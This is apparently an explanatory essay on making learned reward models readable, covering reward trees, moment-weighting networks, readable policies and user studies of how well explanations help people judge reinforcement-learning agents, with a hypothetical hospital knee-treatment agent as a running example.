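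### Readable reasons, unreadable models

The other objection is that a neural network may still determine how the reasons are applied. Nayak and colleagues' network can output "safe clearance" while its reward depends on something else, because it doesn't calculate the reward from the reasons. The two outputs share an internal summary, which may make them more likely to agree but doesn't guarantee it.

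The annotator in Kazantzidis and colleagues' car experiment correctly said that driving on grass is unsafe, but the reward model probably learned a shortcut anyway. The car still drove well when the researchers changed the colour of either the grass or the road, but much worse when they changed both. They think the model had learned to associate grey with road and green with grass.

The same thing can happen with named values. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues' weights are easy to read, but in their work on societies the reward for each value comes from its own neural network. Someone can see that comfort has a weight of 0.3 without knowing what the network rewards as comfort. In *From Weights to Words*, the ten weights determine the predictions, but each dimension is a direction in a space of 4,096 numbers, and a language model generated its name.

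Rubrics move the difficulty to the model that does the marking. Gunjal and colleagues tried adding up separate marks for each criterion and giving the marking model the whole rubric to produce one overall score. The overall score generally worked better, but it doesn't show how the marking model weighed the criteria.

Reasons give people something specific to check, though they don't make a reward model interpretable on their own. A doctor can read fifty of the knee agent's recommendations, decide whether each one takes account of the patient's work, and compare her answers with the marker's. She can't do this with a single score for the whole recommendation, because nobody has said what the score is supposed to measure.

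## Whether a reward model can be made readable without losing performance

A neural network can still fail to use the reasons that people give it. The hospital could avoid this problem with a reward model that people can read directly, such as a short set of rules. The usual objection is that readable models perform worse. If they do, choosing one would mean worse treatment for patients, which is why London objects to a blanket preference for simple models.

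Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, thinks the trade-off between readability and performance is largely a myth. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2019), she argues that simple models often predict about as well as complicated ones when the data consist of meaningful features, such as a person's age. One of her examples is predicting whether someone will be arrested again within two years. Some American courts use COMPAS, a commercial program with a secret formula and more than 130 inputs. Three rules that an algorithm found in the data are about as accurate. They predict a new arrest for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three previous offences, and for anyone with more than three.

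She also gives a general reason to expect such results. Many models usually fit the same data about equally well, and if there are enough of them, at least one is probably simple enough to read. This argument doesn't prove that a simple model exists, and finding one can take a lot of computing.

Rudin is especially critical of post hoc explanations for high-stakes decisions. An explanation that matches the model 90% of the time is wrong the other 10%, and one that always matched it would make the model unnecessary.

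But her examples concern predictions. A reward model's task is harder because an agent will seek out situations where the reward is too high, as the feeding robot did.

### How a reward tree works

Bewley and Lecue build reward models as decision trees. Each situation passes through yes-or-no tests, each on a single number, such as whether the goal is at least a certain distance away. The tests lead to an endpoint, or leaf, and every situation in the same leaf gets the same reward. If a car spends 30 steps in a leaf worth 0.5 and 10 steps in a leaf worth −1, its total reward is 15 − 10 = 5.

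The algorithm has to find the tests, the thresholds and the rewards from people's choices. It works in four stages:

1. It gives each whole trajectory a score, so that trajectories people preferred tend to score higher. For this it uses Thurstone's model of comparisons, a relative of the Bradley–Terry model based on the normal curve.
2. It divides each trajectory's score equally among its steps. The reward for a leaf is the average over all the steps that fall into it.
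3. It grows the tree. At each point it tries every available way of splitting a leaf in two, and keeps the split that best separates steps with high scores from steps with low ones. It stops at 100 leaves.
4. It removes the splits again one by one, and checks how well each smaller tree predicts people's choices. It keeps the tree with the lowest total of prediction error plus 0.01 per leaf, so a bigger tree wins only if it predicts noticeably better.

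In an invented example of stages 2 and 3, three cars each drive for ten steps, and the algorithm considers a split between being near the goal and elsewhere.

| Car | Score per step | Steps near the goal | Steps elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 8 | 2 |
| B | 0 | 2 | 8 |
| C | −1 | 0 | 10 |

The reward near the goal is (8 × 1 + 2 × 0) / 10 = 0.8. Elsewhere it is (2 × 1 + 8 × 0 − 10 × 1) / 20 = −0.4. To judge the split, the algorithm adds up the squared differences between each step's score and the reward of its leaf. Without a split, every step gets the average reward of 0 and the total is 20. With the split, the total falls to 10.4. Splitting by the colour of the sky would leave the total at 20 if each car had spent half its time under each colour, so the algorithm would choose the split by distance.

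The weak point is the equal division of credit in stage 2. Car A gets as much credit for its two steps elsewhere as for reaching the goal. If good trajectories regularly contain something irrelevant, the tree will reward it. Bewley and Lecue tried dividing the credit more carefully, but this gave extreme rewards to leaves that only a few trajectories had visited, and it made growing the tree much slower. They settled for the cruder rule partly because they were using a tree, since equal division was more robust and let them grow the tree with standard software.

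They also tried the Bradley–Terry model in stage 1, but it gave a few trajectories enormous scores, and a single mistaken answer could reorder the whole ranking.

### Four tasks and 62 people

Bewley and Lecue tested the method on four simulated tasks: balancing a pendulum, landing a spacecraft, finding food in a maze while avoiding lava (FoodLava), and driving a car past four obstacles to a goal (RoboCar). They first trained an agent on each task's original reward function and recorded its trajectories throughout training, including its clumsy early attempts. They then learned a tree from comparisons of those trajectories and trained new agents on the tree.

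In one experiment, a program made 600 synthetic choices per task by adding up the original reward. Agents trained with a tree learned from these choices did as well as agents trained on the original reward on the pendulum and RoboCar, and slightly worse on the spacecraft and FoodLava. This is impressive for so few choices. But nobody trained a neural reward model on the same choices, so the experiment doesn't measure how much performance was lost by using a tree instead.

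In another experiment, 62 people each judged ten pairs of videos per task, giving 620 choices per task. On the pendulum and the spacecraft, agents trained on these choices did only slightly worse than agents trained on synthetic ones. The method failed on FoodLava and RoboCar. The participants had ranked the tasks by how hard they were to judge, and that ranking predicted where the method would work.

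In FoodLava, the food is in one corner at the top of the maze. Most of the recorded trajectories that reached the top third went on to the food, so the tree gave a high reward to the whole top third. The agent learned to reach that area but had no incentive to continue to the food.

The survey was at a disadvantage because its answers arrived over a week and the researchers updated the tree only at the end. In the synthetic experiment, the algorithm updated the tree after every 60 choices and asked more about trajectories that might be overrated. Bewley and Lecue think people's choices would have produced better trees with updates like these.

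### A car rewarded for facing the wrong way

In RoboCar, some of the agents' trips reached the goal. On others, the car made no move towards the goal and just drove straight ahead. The tree learned from the survey shows why. In simplified form, it says:

| Situation | Reward |
|---|---|
| Less than 1.16 from the goal | Highest |
| Between 1.16 and 5.84 from the goal | Positive, but smaller |
| Further away, and more than about 1.7 to either side of the starting line | Negative |
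| Further away, near the starting line, facing away from the goal | Positive |
| Further away, near the starting line, not facing away | Negative |

The top two rows are sensible. The other three reward the car for staying in a narrow corridor while facing away from the goal. "Facing away" means that the car points at least about 120 degrees away from the goal.

Suppose the goal starts behind the car. The car is already in the corridor and facing away, so it earns a positive reward by driving straight on. To reach the goal it would have to turn round, and the tree penalises it for pointing towards the goal until it gets within 5.84. On one such trip near the end of training, the car never turned round, but its learned reward was still in the top 10% of all trips.

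Bewley and Lecue traced both bad rules to the recorded trajectories. The goal appears in a random place, but the car always starts facing right. Goals on the right are easier to reach, so most successful cars had driven roughly straight ahead. They rarely left the corridor, so the tree learned to reward being in it.

The rule about direction arises because successful cars often turned away from the goal at first to get round an obstacle, while many unsuccessful ones drove directly at the goal, hit an obstacle and stayed stuck for many steps. A car that was far from the goal and pointing at it was therefore more likely to be in a bad trajectory than a good one. The thresholds for left and right are almost the same, which suggests that the rule reflects a regular feature of the task rather than an accident in the data.

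Longer training would probably not have fixed the failed trips, though a developer who saw only those trips might have blamed the policy and tried it. The researchers broke down the reward by leaf and found that the agent had learned to stay in the corridor by about episode 50 of 1,000. Its visits to the goal peaked around episode 700 and then declined. With the tree, a developer could identify better remedies, such as starting the car in different directions or penalising contact with obstacles. Contact was among the tree's inputs, so the tree could have included a test for it, but perhaps the participants hadn't penalised collisions consistently.

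This is better evidence for readable reward models than the saliency maps of the feeding robot. Tien and colleagues needed a trained agent's bad behaviour to make their maps, but anyone could have read the rule about facing away before training an agent on it. Explaining where the rule came from still required people who knew the task well, because the tree's faulty rules don't mention obstacles.

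Bewley and Lecue didn't train a neural network on the same 620 choices, so it is also unclear whether the tree structure made this reward model worse. A network might have learned the same corridor, as networks learned similar shortcuts in other experiments, or it might have divided the credit more sensibly.

### Choosing which moments to explain

Zhang and Kashima take a more cautious approach, leaving the reward model as a neural network and training it to identify the moments that matter, so that people know which examples to look at. Most of a game is uneventful, so randomly chosen frames may mostly show how the model scores moments when little is happening.

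Their network turns each situation s into a list of numbers, e(s). It then calculates a weight for the situation, w(s), and a raw score, which is the sum of the numbers in e(s) multiplied by a fixed list of learned coefficients θ. The reward is the product:

reward(s) = w(s) × (θ · e(s))

For instance, a weight of 0.5 and a raw score of 4 give a reward of 2. The rewards then go into the Bradley–Terry formula as usual. A situation counts as important if its weight is far from zero in either direction.

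Training reduces this total:

total penalty = choice penalty + λ₁ × size of the weights + λ₂ × changes between neighbouring weights

λ₁ and λ₂ are numbers that set how much the two extra penalties count. The penalty on size pushes most weights towards zero, on the assumption that only a few moments decide which clip people prefer. The penalty on changes reflects the fact that important events usually last for several steps. Suppose that the weights over five steps are 0, 0, 0.8, 0.8, 0. Their sizes add up to 1.6 and the squared changes to 1.28. The weights 0.8, 0, 0.8, 0, 0 have the same total size, but their squared changes add up to 1.92, so training favours the unbroken event. When the researchers applied both penalties at full strength from the start, nearly all the weights became zero, so they increased the penalties gradually.

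They then examined the highest-weighted moment in each of 60 clips from BeamRider, an Atari game in which the player shoots at enemy spacecraft. By their own judgement, about 75% of these moments were critical to the game. The most common kind, a quarter of all 60, showed the player's ship being destroyed. Some of the rest showed the ship flying or firing in open space, and in 8.3% of the clips the screen was only flickering.

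A developer could learn from the network's mistakes. The screen flickers when a ship is destroyed, and the network seems to have treated the flicker as the event. It also gave high weights to moments after the player had lost a life rather than to the moment the missile hit. The 75% is harder to interpret, because the researchers didn't report how many randomly chosen moments they would have judged critical, and they knew which moments their method had picked.

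Their other test, which didn't depend on anyone's judgement, showed that the weights identify steps an imitator needs. They took recordings of expert behaviour on four simulated robot tasks, removed the steps with the highest weights, and trained agents to imitate what was left. On three of the tasks, performance fell sharply when they removed the 10% of steps with the highest weights. Removing 40% at random didn't reduce performance on those three tasks and reduced it by about 10% on the fourth.

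That isn't quite the same as explaining the reward model, because the predicted choice depends on the whole reward. A situation with a weight of 0.1 and a raw score of 20 affects the choice as much as one with a weight of 1 and a raw score of 2. The researchers also tried removing the steps with the largest rewards, but this harmed the imitators on only some of the tasks. They suggest that large rewards mark the completion of a task rather than the decisions leading up to it. If they are right, the weights and the rewards highlight different moments. Someone who wants to know why the reward model prefers one clip to another should probably look at the rewards.

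Performance fell little or not at all on most tasks. Zhang and Kashima compared their method with the standard one on 17 datasets, nine from Atari games and eight from simulated robots, with 5,000 pairs of clips for each. Agents trained on their rewards did better on nine datasets, slightly worse on four, and clearly worse on the other four (one game and three robot datasets). The researchers suggest that the method works less well when the true reward depends on every step, as it may for a walking robot. The knee agent would have the same difficulty, since a patient's pain matters every month and not just at a few critical moments.

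All the choices in these experiments were synthetic, so it isn't known whether people's choices would produce such tidy weights. The reward model is also still a neural network, so a developer who looks at the highlighted moments has to guess what the network responded to in them.

### Whether trees can handle harder tasks

Zhang and Kashima object that reward trees don't scale to complex tasks with many inputs. The objection looked reasonable when the only evidence came from tasks like FoodLava, which has two inputs (the agent's horizontal and vertical position), and RoboCar, which has nine.

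Later in 2022, Bewley, Lawry and colleagues applied trees to three simulated fast-jet tasks in *Reward Learning with Trees*. In Follow, the jet has to turn and fly alongside another aircraft. In Chase, it has to stay near an aircraft that turns at random, without dropping below a safe altitude. In Land, it has to approach a runway. Preferences suit these tasks because experts can recognise good flying but often can't say exactly what makes it good.

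The researchers also changed how the tree grows. For each possible split, the new version counts how many of the choices the tree would then get wrong, and it keeps the split with the fewest mistakes. It also regrows the tree from scratch after each new trajectory, because trees grown from an earlier version tended to get stuck with its bad splits.

Each run used 1,000 synthetic choices between 200 trajectories. The table gives the median regret over ten runs. Regret is how far an agent fell short of one using the true reward, and 100% would mean it did no better than an agent acting at random.

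| Task | Neural network | Tree with the new splitting rule | Tree with the original rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follow | 0.0% | 12.0% | 28.4% |
| Chase | −3.0% | 4.0% | 12.6% |
| Land | 1.4% | 5.0% | 6.2% |

A negative figure means the agent did better than one using the true reward, perhaps because the learned reward gave it more guidance along the way.

The neural network performed best on every task, but the new trees were fairly close on two of them. The trees had only about 20 leaves, few enough for a patient person to read. When the researchers reduced the number of choices or added errors to them, the gap between trees and networks mostly stayed the same or shrank. Both tolerated an error rate of about 20% before performance dropped much.

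On Follow and Land, the trees predicted the choices more accurately than the networks did but produced worse agents. A hospital that compared a tree with a network on accuracy alone could therefore wrongly conclude that choosing the readable model would not make the agent worse.

The jet's inputs matter a great deal here. In *Learning Interpretable Models of Aircraft Handling Behaviour*, a later version of the study, Bewley, Lawry and Richards (2023) explain that they consulted engineers to define 30 features, such as altitude, distance to the other aircraft and g-force. The true rewards used only these features, so the trees just had to pick out the right ones. An agent that plays an Atari game typically receives a grid of 84 by 84 pixels, or 7,056 numbers. A tree could test whether pixel 3,012 is brighter than 0.4, but the result wouldn't help anyone understand the reward.

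Trees can handle 30 meaningful numbers as input, perhaps more than their critics expected, but they are a poor fit for raw images or text. Rudin also assumed meaningful features in her claim about simple models. Researchers have tried to extract such features from language models themselves with sparse autoencoders.

### From a leaf back to the choices

The best tree for Chase had 17 leaves. The true reward depended on the distance to the other aircraft, whether it was in the line of sight, the jet's roll, and whether the jet was below an altitude of 50. The tree used all four and correctly identified the altitude threshold of 50. Agents trained on the tree went below that altitude on only 8 of 500 flights.

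Reading the tree also revealed its mistakes. The ideal distance was 20, but the smallest distance the tree tested for was 43.3. Bewley and colleagues think there may have been too few choices between flights that differed in distance. One leaf gave credit to a jet very far from its target, and that leaf contained only one step from one good flight. The tree also used some features that the true reward didn't. This may have been harmless or even helpful, as the agent using the tree did slightly better than one using the true reward.

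The tree's most useful feature, at least for the hospital, is that people can trace a reward back to the choices behind it. The leaf for low altitude contained 30 steps from four flights. The researchers looked up all 49 comparisons between a flight that had entered this leaf and one that had entered the neighbouring leaf for higher altitudes. In every case, the program had chosen the flight that stayed higher.

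If the knee agent had a reward tree, the hospital could tell the tiler which comparisons had produced any rule she objected to. If the clinicians remembered the cases, they might be able to defend the rule or admit that it was a mistake. With a neural network, each comparison slightly adjusts many numbers, so there is no similar list of comparisons to look up for a rule.

The tree can also explain a single flight. In one of the 200 flights, the reward rose over the first 16 steps as the jet closed in on its target, then dropped suddenly when the jet fell below 50. Bewley and colleagues suggest that a pilot could use this kind of explanation to see what went wrong, but no pilots took part in the study because collecting their choices would have been expensive.

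### Readable policies

An agent trained on a reward tree can still be hard to understand. Bewley and Lecue trained neural network policies on their trees. The jet instead predicted the results of possible plans and chose the plan with the highest reward. A reader can use the tree to see why a plan scored well, but the predictions came from five neural networks, which are hard to interpret.

Milani and colleagues instead make the policy a decision tree. A programmer supplies the reward function, and people's preferences determine which tree to use. A short description of each policy gives its average reward, depth, number of leaves and whether it uses a particular input or action. A person compares two policies, and the algorithm estimates how much weight that person gives to each item.

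Suppose, using invented numbers, that one policy scores 1.0 for performance and 0.2 for simplicity, and another scores 0.94 and 0.9. A person who gives performance a weight of 0.7 and simplicity 0.3 would rate them at 0.76 and 0.93, and should get the simpler policy. A person with weights of 0.95 and 0.05 would rate them at 0.96 and 0.94, and should get the better performer. Letting each person's weights decide seems right, since a doctor who has to check every recommendation may reasonably want a different policy from a researcher running a simulation.

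The method first trains an expert agent and makes trees that imitate it. In each round after that, it leaves out any policy that another policy beats on every item, since comparing those would reveal nothing about a person's priorities, and asks the person about a pair for which the answer is uncertain. It then updates its estimates and makes new trees for the next round by swapping branches between good ones and making random changes.

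Milani and colleagues tested the method with 35 sets of simulated preferences on two tasks, balancing a pole on a cart and driving along a road with potholes. They scaled the scores so that 1 is the best tree they could find for a given set of preferences. The method averaged 0.99 on the pole task after 20 questions and 0.98 on the driving task after 40. Without breeding new trees, it averaged 0.89 and 0.94.

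These figures don't show that policies can be made readable without losing performance. The researchers chose the two tasks because a decision tree can represent a policy with the highest possible reward, so using a tree instead of a network didn't require giving up reward. The scores also combine reward with the other items, and a tree can score well by being small if the simulated person prefers small trees.

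They do mention one case where performance drops severely. Developers can train a "soft" tree much like a neural network by letting each test give a partial yes and a partial no. Such a tree mixes all its branches together, so people usually convert it into an ordinary tree before reading it. According to Milani and colleagues, the converted tree performs far worse. The readable tree is then a poor copy of the one that worked, and Rudin makes a similar complaint about post hoc explanations.

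### Where the trade-off appears

The largest loss in the aircraft study was on Follow, which is odd because Follow had the simplest true reward. That reward was a weighted sum of the distance to the other aircraft, the speed at which the gap was changing, and the difference in tilt.

Trees approximate sums poorly because each leaf gives a single reward. Suppose a reward falls steadily from 0 to −100 as the distance grows from 0 to 100. A tree with four equal leaves has to give the same reward, −12.5, everywhere between 0 and 25, so an agent at 25 has no reason to come closer. Eight leaves would halve the error. But if the reward depends on three features and each needs four levels, the tree may need 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 leaves, which few people would want to read. This can't fully explain the loss in performance, since the Land task had a longer sum and a smaller loss, but Land also had several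 sudden penalties, which suit a tree better. Bewley and colleagues found that the performance gap narrowed as the true reward became less like a plain sum, but they say this needs more experiments.

For Follow, the weighted sum itself was a readable model with no loss. It has three numbers and is easier to read than a tree with 20 leaves, so the tree's 12% loss comes partly from choosing the wrong readable form. This supports Rudin's view that a simple model is often available, but a developer who has only people's choices to learn from wouldn't know in advance which form to use.

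Rudin also argues that readable models can end up performing better, because people who can see what is wrong with a model can improve the data and try again. Most of these experiments stop after the first attempt, so they don't test this. The closest to a test is a small experiment in which Bewley and Lecue updated the tree while the agent was learning, with one of the researchers making the choices.

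In the first attempt at landing the spacecraft, the researchers stopped updating the tree after 100 practice landings. The agent then got better at earning the learned reward but worse at landing. The tree showed that the agent crashed because it was rewarded for being close to the ground at any speed. In the second attempt, the researchers spread the same number of choices over 190 landings. The new tree penalised fast descents, and the agent landed almost as well as one trained on the true reward. FoodLava improved in the same way. The tree deserves only some of the credit, because the true reward first revealed the problem and the remedy was just to ask questions for longer. The choices also came from one researcher who knows the method well and is not a typical annotator.

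The hospital is in a fairly good position to use a readable reward model. Its records are mostly named features, such as pain scores and blood sugar, and its staff would know what each test in a tree meant. It might have to accept a few percent less reward than it would get with a neural network, though that figure comes from simulated jets and could easily be different for knees. The loss would also be in predicted or simulated reward, which matters little if the reward leaves out something patients need. A tree can't test for kneeling if nobody recorded who could kneel. But someone has to list the features before the tree can be built, and the tiler could read that list too and check whether kneeling is on it.

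## Whether explanations help people judge an agent

People can misread a reward tree or a list of features and still feel sure they understood it. Testing explanations on people can reveal this, but researchers don't do it often. *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification* (Towers, Du and colleagues, 2025) cites a survey by Milani, Topin and others that covered 74 papers on explaining reinforcement learning agents. Only 16 of the papers included a user study.

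How to test an explanation depends on what the person wants to do with it, because an explanation could serve one purpose well and be useless for another. The hospital's clinicians may want to correct the agent, so the test for them is whether the explanation helps them improve it. The tiler's doctor has to decide when to rely on the agent, so the test is whether the explanation leads the doctor to follow good recommendations and ignore bad ones. The tiler may want to contest a recommendation, so the test is whether the explanation helps her recognise when she has grounds to.

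### Four goals for Ms. Pacman

Towers and colleagues tested something that would help with all three, namely whether people can tell what goal an agent is pursuing. In the Atari game Ms. Pacman, the player eats dots in a maze while ghosts chase her. If she eats an energy pill, she can eat the ghosts for a short time. The researchers trained four agents, each on a different reward function:

- **Eat dots:** 1 point for each dot.
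- **Hunt ghosts:** 1 point for each energy pill and 1 for each ghost eaten.
- **Survive:** 0.5 points for every time step alive.
- **Lose a life:** −0.5 points for every time step alive, so the agent does best by dying quickly.

They then recruited 100 people online. Participants saw a moment from the game with an explanation of one agent's behaviour, and picked the goal they thought the agent had. They answered four questions with each of these kinds of explanation:

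- **Similar video:** a clip from the agent's training that starts in a similar situation and shows what the agent might do next.
- **Reward forecast:** a description and a chart of the rewards the agent expects over the next 40 steps.
- **Next action:** a plain description of what the agent is about to do.
- **Saliency map:** a map of what on the screen most affects the agent's next action.

Guessing would get 25% right. In the table, "confident answers" are those that participants marked as confident or very confident.

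| Explanation | Correct answers | Share of confident answers | Correct among confident answers | Self-rated understanding (out of 5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Similar video | 53.0% | 68% | 57% | 3.56 |
| Reward forecast | 34.9% | 45% | 37% | 3.01 |
| Next action | 28.7% | 55% | 28% | 3.50 |
| Saliency map | 22.5% | 47% | 24% | 3.23 |

Participants clearly did better than guessing for every goal only when they had the videos. With videos, 44 of the 100 participants got at least three of their four questions right. With each of the other explanations, no more than nine did.

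With the reward forecast, participants did better than guessing mostly because of one goal. They identified the agent that was trying to lose a life 50.5% of the time, but averaged only about 30% on the other three goals. Losing a life was the only goal with negative rewards, so participants could identify that agent just by noticing the minus sign.

With descriptions of the next action, participants were right about the survival goal 46.5% of the time, but this figure may overstate how much the descriptions helped. Participants chose "survive" for 36% of all their answers with this explanation, so they would have got about 36% of the survival questions right by giving that answer equally often without reading anything.

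The most successful explanation was the one closest to watching the agent play. Towers and colleagues had no comparison group that watched ordinary clips, so it isn't clear whether choosing a similar situation made the videos more useful.

### Why saliency maps misled people

With saliency maps, the most common answer was wrong for all four goals. When the agent's goal was to lose a life, 37 of 100 answers were "eat dots", and no other answer got more than 25. Towers and colleagues suggest that the parts of the screen people consider important for a given goal may differ from the parts that influence the neural network.

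A saliency map also doesn't show how an agent responds to what the map marks, which people need to know to judge the agent. An agent whose goal is to survive runs away from a ghost, and one whose goal is to die runs towards it, but the ghost could be equally bright in both agents' maps.

This problem is separate from the doubts that *Exploratory Not Explanatory* raised about whether maps reveal what an agent depends on, because even a perfectly faithful map that highlights the ghost could lead people to infer the wrong goal.

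An earlier experiment suggests that saliency maps can help when people also see another kind of explanation. Anderson, Dodge and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals*, divided 124 people into four groups and asked them about an agent in a simple strategy game. One group saw saliency maps, another saw bars showing how much of each type of reward the agent expected, a third saw both and a fourth saw neither. Only the people who saw both understood the agent significantly better than those who saw neither. One plausible reason is that the map drew attention to an object and the bars showed whether the agent expected to gain or lose by it.

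### Feeling sure and being right

Participants in the Ms. Pacman study were often confident and wrong. When shown descriptions of the next action, they were very confident about 48 answers but got 21% of those right, which is worse than guessing. Confidence was a better guide to accuracy with videos. Participants who saw them were right 31% of the time when unconfident, 56% when confident and 60% when very confident.

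Participants' sense of having understood was also a poor guide to their accuracy. They rated their understanding of the videos at 3.56 and of the next-action descriptions at 3.50, but their accuracy differed by 24 percentage points. This isn't very surprising, because "Ms. Pacman will move left" is easy to understand but gives almost no information about what she is trying to achieve. A developer who asks people whether an explanation was clear could therefore choose one that is clear but uninformative.

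Participants' knowledge of AI or of the game didn't predict how well they did, and people who spent longer on the questions were only slightly more accurate. According to Towers and colleagues, two earlier studies also found that people performed poorly but were highly confident. In one, Septon and others asked people which of two agents was better, and in the other, Huber and others asked which rewards an agent prioritized.

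These figures have limitations. The typical participant spent 14 minutes on the whole survey, and several said that the task or the explanations confused them. The agents also made occasional mistakes, which would make their goals harder to recognise. An engineer with more time and the ability to run extra tests would probably do better.

In other ways, the task was easier than a developer's job. The researchers had coded the rewards that the agents learned from, so they could give participants four options and be certain that one was right. In PbRL, nobody has such a list. The car that Bewley and Lecue trained had learned to stay in a corridor, facing away from its goal, and it is hard to imagine anyone listing that as an option.

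### Describing the reward function

If people struggle to work out an agent's goal from its behaviour, a developer could tell them the reward function. Lindsay Sanneman and Julie Shah of MIT have studied this approach for several years. Their 2021 proposal, *Explaining Reward Functions to Humans for Better Human-Robot Collaboration*, covers reward functions that are weighted sums of features and compares two broad ways of explaining them.

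One way to explain an agent is to describe the features and their weights. For the knee agent, the hospital could list every feature, list only the most important ones, or combine several into a group such as "pain". The other is to show the agent's behaviour. The hospital could present the treatment histories that score highest and lowest on the agent's own reward, or show what the agent does when a wrong action would have serious consequences.

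Sanneman and Shah also proposed four tests of whether a person has understood:

1. Describe in your own words how the agent makes decisions.
2. Pick the features it uses from a list and say how much each one matters.
3. Look at several trajectories and choose the one the agent's reward function rates highest.
4. Demonstrate the best behaviour according to that reward function.

In the trajectory test, a person predicts which trajectory the reward function will score higher, whereas in PbRL the reward function usually has to predict the person's choice. A hospital could give the test to its clinicians quite easily, since they already compare histories.

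Sanneman and Shah expected descriptions to work better for simple tasks and demonstrations of behaviour for complicated ones. The results in *An Empirical Study of Reward Explanations With Human-Robot Interaction Applications* (2022) don't fit this prediction very well, because listing the features and weights worked well however many features there were. Grouped features were the next most effective, and they took less effort when the reward function was complicated. People generally found the task harder and understood less when there were more features.

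In a later paper, *Validating metrics for reward alignment in human-autonomy teaming*, Sanneman and Shah (2023) distinguish two kinds of understanding, knowing what an agent values and knowing how it will behave. Someone may know that the knee agent puts most weight on pain and still be unable to predict what it will recommend to a diabetic tiler.

The researchers separately score how well a person knows what the agent values and how well they know its behaviour. For values, they turn the agent's ranking of features and the person's guess at it into ordered pairs, then divide the number of pairs the rankings share by the number of different pairs across both. Suppose the agent ranks pain above infection and infection above kneeling, while a patient thinks it ranks pain first, kneeling second and infection third. Both rankings put pain above infection and above kneeling, but they order infection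 and kneeling differently. They share two of four different pairs, so the score is 0.5. For behaviour, the researchers ask the person to demonstrate the task. If the best possible demonstration earns 10 points, the worst earns 0 and the person's earns 7, the score is 0.7.

### How much detail people can use

*An Information Bottleneck Characterization of the Understanding-Workload Tradeoff in Human-Centered Explainable AI* (Sanneman, Tucker and Shah, 2023) used these scores to study how much an explanation can leave out. In one experiment, 51 people looked at coloured maps of a five-by-five grid in which each square had a reward between −1 and 1. The maps grouped the squares into one to eight regions, each shown in a single colour.

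A map can distort the reward by putting squares with very different values in the same region. If a region contains squares worth 0.8 and 1.0, the best single value for it is 0.9, and the squared error for each square is 0.01. If it contains squares worth −1 and 1, the best value is 0 and the squared error for each is 1. The average of these errors measures the map's distortion. The researchers made some maps that minimized this distortion, and others that were just as detailed but grouped the squares badly, for example into vertical strips.

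As distortion increased, people got worse at ranking the squares and at finding a route that collected a lot of reward. The correlations were −0.83 and −0.97 for ranking in two grids, and −0.68 and −0.63 for routes. More detailed maps also took more effort, although this link was statistically significant in only one of the grids when the researchers analysed them separately.

In a second experiment, 47 people did a similar task in which the reward depended on colours. More accurate explanations again went with better rankings, but not with better routes. Sanneman and colleagues think the pictures were harder to read here. Telling people what an agent values also may not be enough for them to work out what it will do.

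Sanneman (2023), in the MIT thesis *Transparent Value Alignment*, concludes from these and other experiments that complete information about a reward function means more work for the reader. Grouping features is a promising compromise, but the right groups depend on the task and the person. "Mobility" might be a good group for a retired patient, but it could hide the only thing the tiler wants to know.

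Sanneman and colleagues mention learning from human feedback as an application, but the reward functions in these experiments came from the researchers, not from people's choices, so the full explanations were guaranteed to be accurate. A developer with a neural reward model has no list of features and weights to share, and would first have to produce an approximate one that might be wrong. The experiments are more relevant to reward models that people can read directly. They suggest that people can use such a model if it is small, but that a hospital shouldn't expect patients to find one with 30 features very useful.

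### Correcting the agent

People may not need to understand all of an agent to correct it. In *Robots That Know What to Ask* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026), a person demonstrates how to carry a mug across a table by guiding a robot arm by hand, and the robot learns from these demonstrations. The person is supposed to keep the mug upright, near the table, and away from a laptop and people. Because this is a lot to attend to at once, some demonstrations may accidentally pass close to the laptop.

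The robot looks for this by checking how much each feature varies. Suppose the mug tilts by 1, 2 and 1 degrees in three demonstrations, while its distance from the laptop is 10, 40 and 25 centimetres. The person was probably controlling the tilt. The distance may have varied because the person didn't care about the laptop or because they weren't paying attention to it, and the demonstrations don't show which. The robot therefore names the distance as the unclear feature and asks for more demonstrations.

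Merker and colleagues used a real robot to test this kind of request on 12 people. Each person gave demonstrations under all three conditions. The researchers measured how much these demonstrations improved the learned reward function, on a scale where 1 is roughly the gap between the best and worst trajectories.

| Condition | What the robot did before asking | Change in reward | Reported effort | People who preferred it |
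|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unguided | Nothing | −0.018 | 28.1 | 2 |
| Rollout | Moved the mug as its current reward function recommended | −0.016 | 28.3 | 5 |
| Explanation | Named the feature it was uncertain about | +0.021 | 25.6 | 5 |

Only the explanation condition improved the reward function, and its difference from the other two conditions was statistically significant. The improvement was small, about 2% of the scale. The differences in effort and preference were not statistically significant.

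The improvement depended on how the algorithm used the demonstrations. In the explanation condition, it treated them as strong evidence about the named feature and weak evidence about everything else. When the researchers gave all the evidence equal weight, the change for the explanation condition fell to −0.017, about the same as for the other conditions. When they used the uneven weighting in every condition, the differences between conditions were no longer significant. The explanation may therefore have helped mainly by letting the algorithm assume what the person was concentrating on.

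Still, people did behave differently. After hearing the explanation, nearly all of them said they had emphasised the right feature, but after watching the robot make its mistake, they often picked the wrong one. This is some evidence that watching an agent isn't enough to find out what it has failed to learn.

The researchers made sure that the robot always named the right feature, so the study doesn't show what would happen if it named the wrong one. People also gave demonstrations rather than choices, though a similar approach might work for PbRL. The hospital's software could report that it was uncertain about kneeling, then show clinicians pairs of histories that differ mainly in whether the patient could kneel. But the robot's reward function was a weighted sum of four named features. If kneeling isn't a feature in the hospital's model, the software can't report uncertainty about it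 or choose pairs to test it.

Researchers now have a tool that could test explanations with PbRL directly. Chouliaras, Connolly and Chatzopoulos (2026), in *Themis*, describe a free platform for training agents from people's preferences in more than 200 simulated environments. It shows people pairs of clips through a website and collects their choices. It can also generate an explanation for people to see before they choose, using one of three built-in methods:

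- **Integrated Gradients** estimates how much each part of an input contributed to the output by changing the input gradually from a blank one.
- **Kernel SHAP** estimates the same thing by leaving out different combinations of parts.
- **TracInCP** estimates which training examples had the most influence on an output.

The last of these might interest the hospital, which could use it to trace a recommendation back to the clinicians' choices, a little like looking up the comparisons behind a leaf in a reward tree.

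Chouliaras and colleagues don't report any test of these explanations on people. Their reward models learned from synthetic choices in three Atari games, and scripted bots simulated up to 1,000 users to test whether the website could handle the load. They note that the explanation methods made experiments take longer but didn't otherwise affect the results. One would expect this, because the program making the choices doesn't read the explanations.

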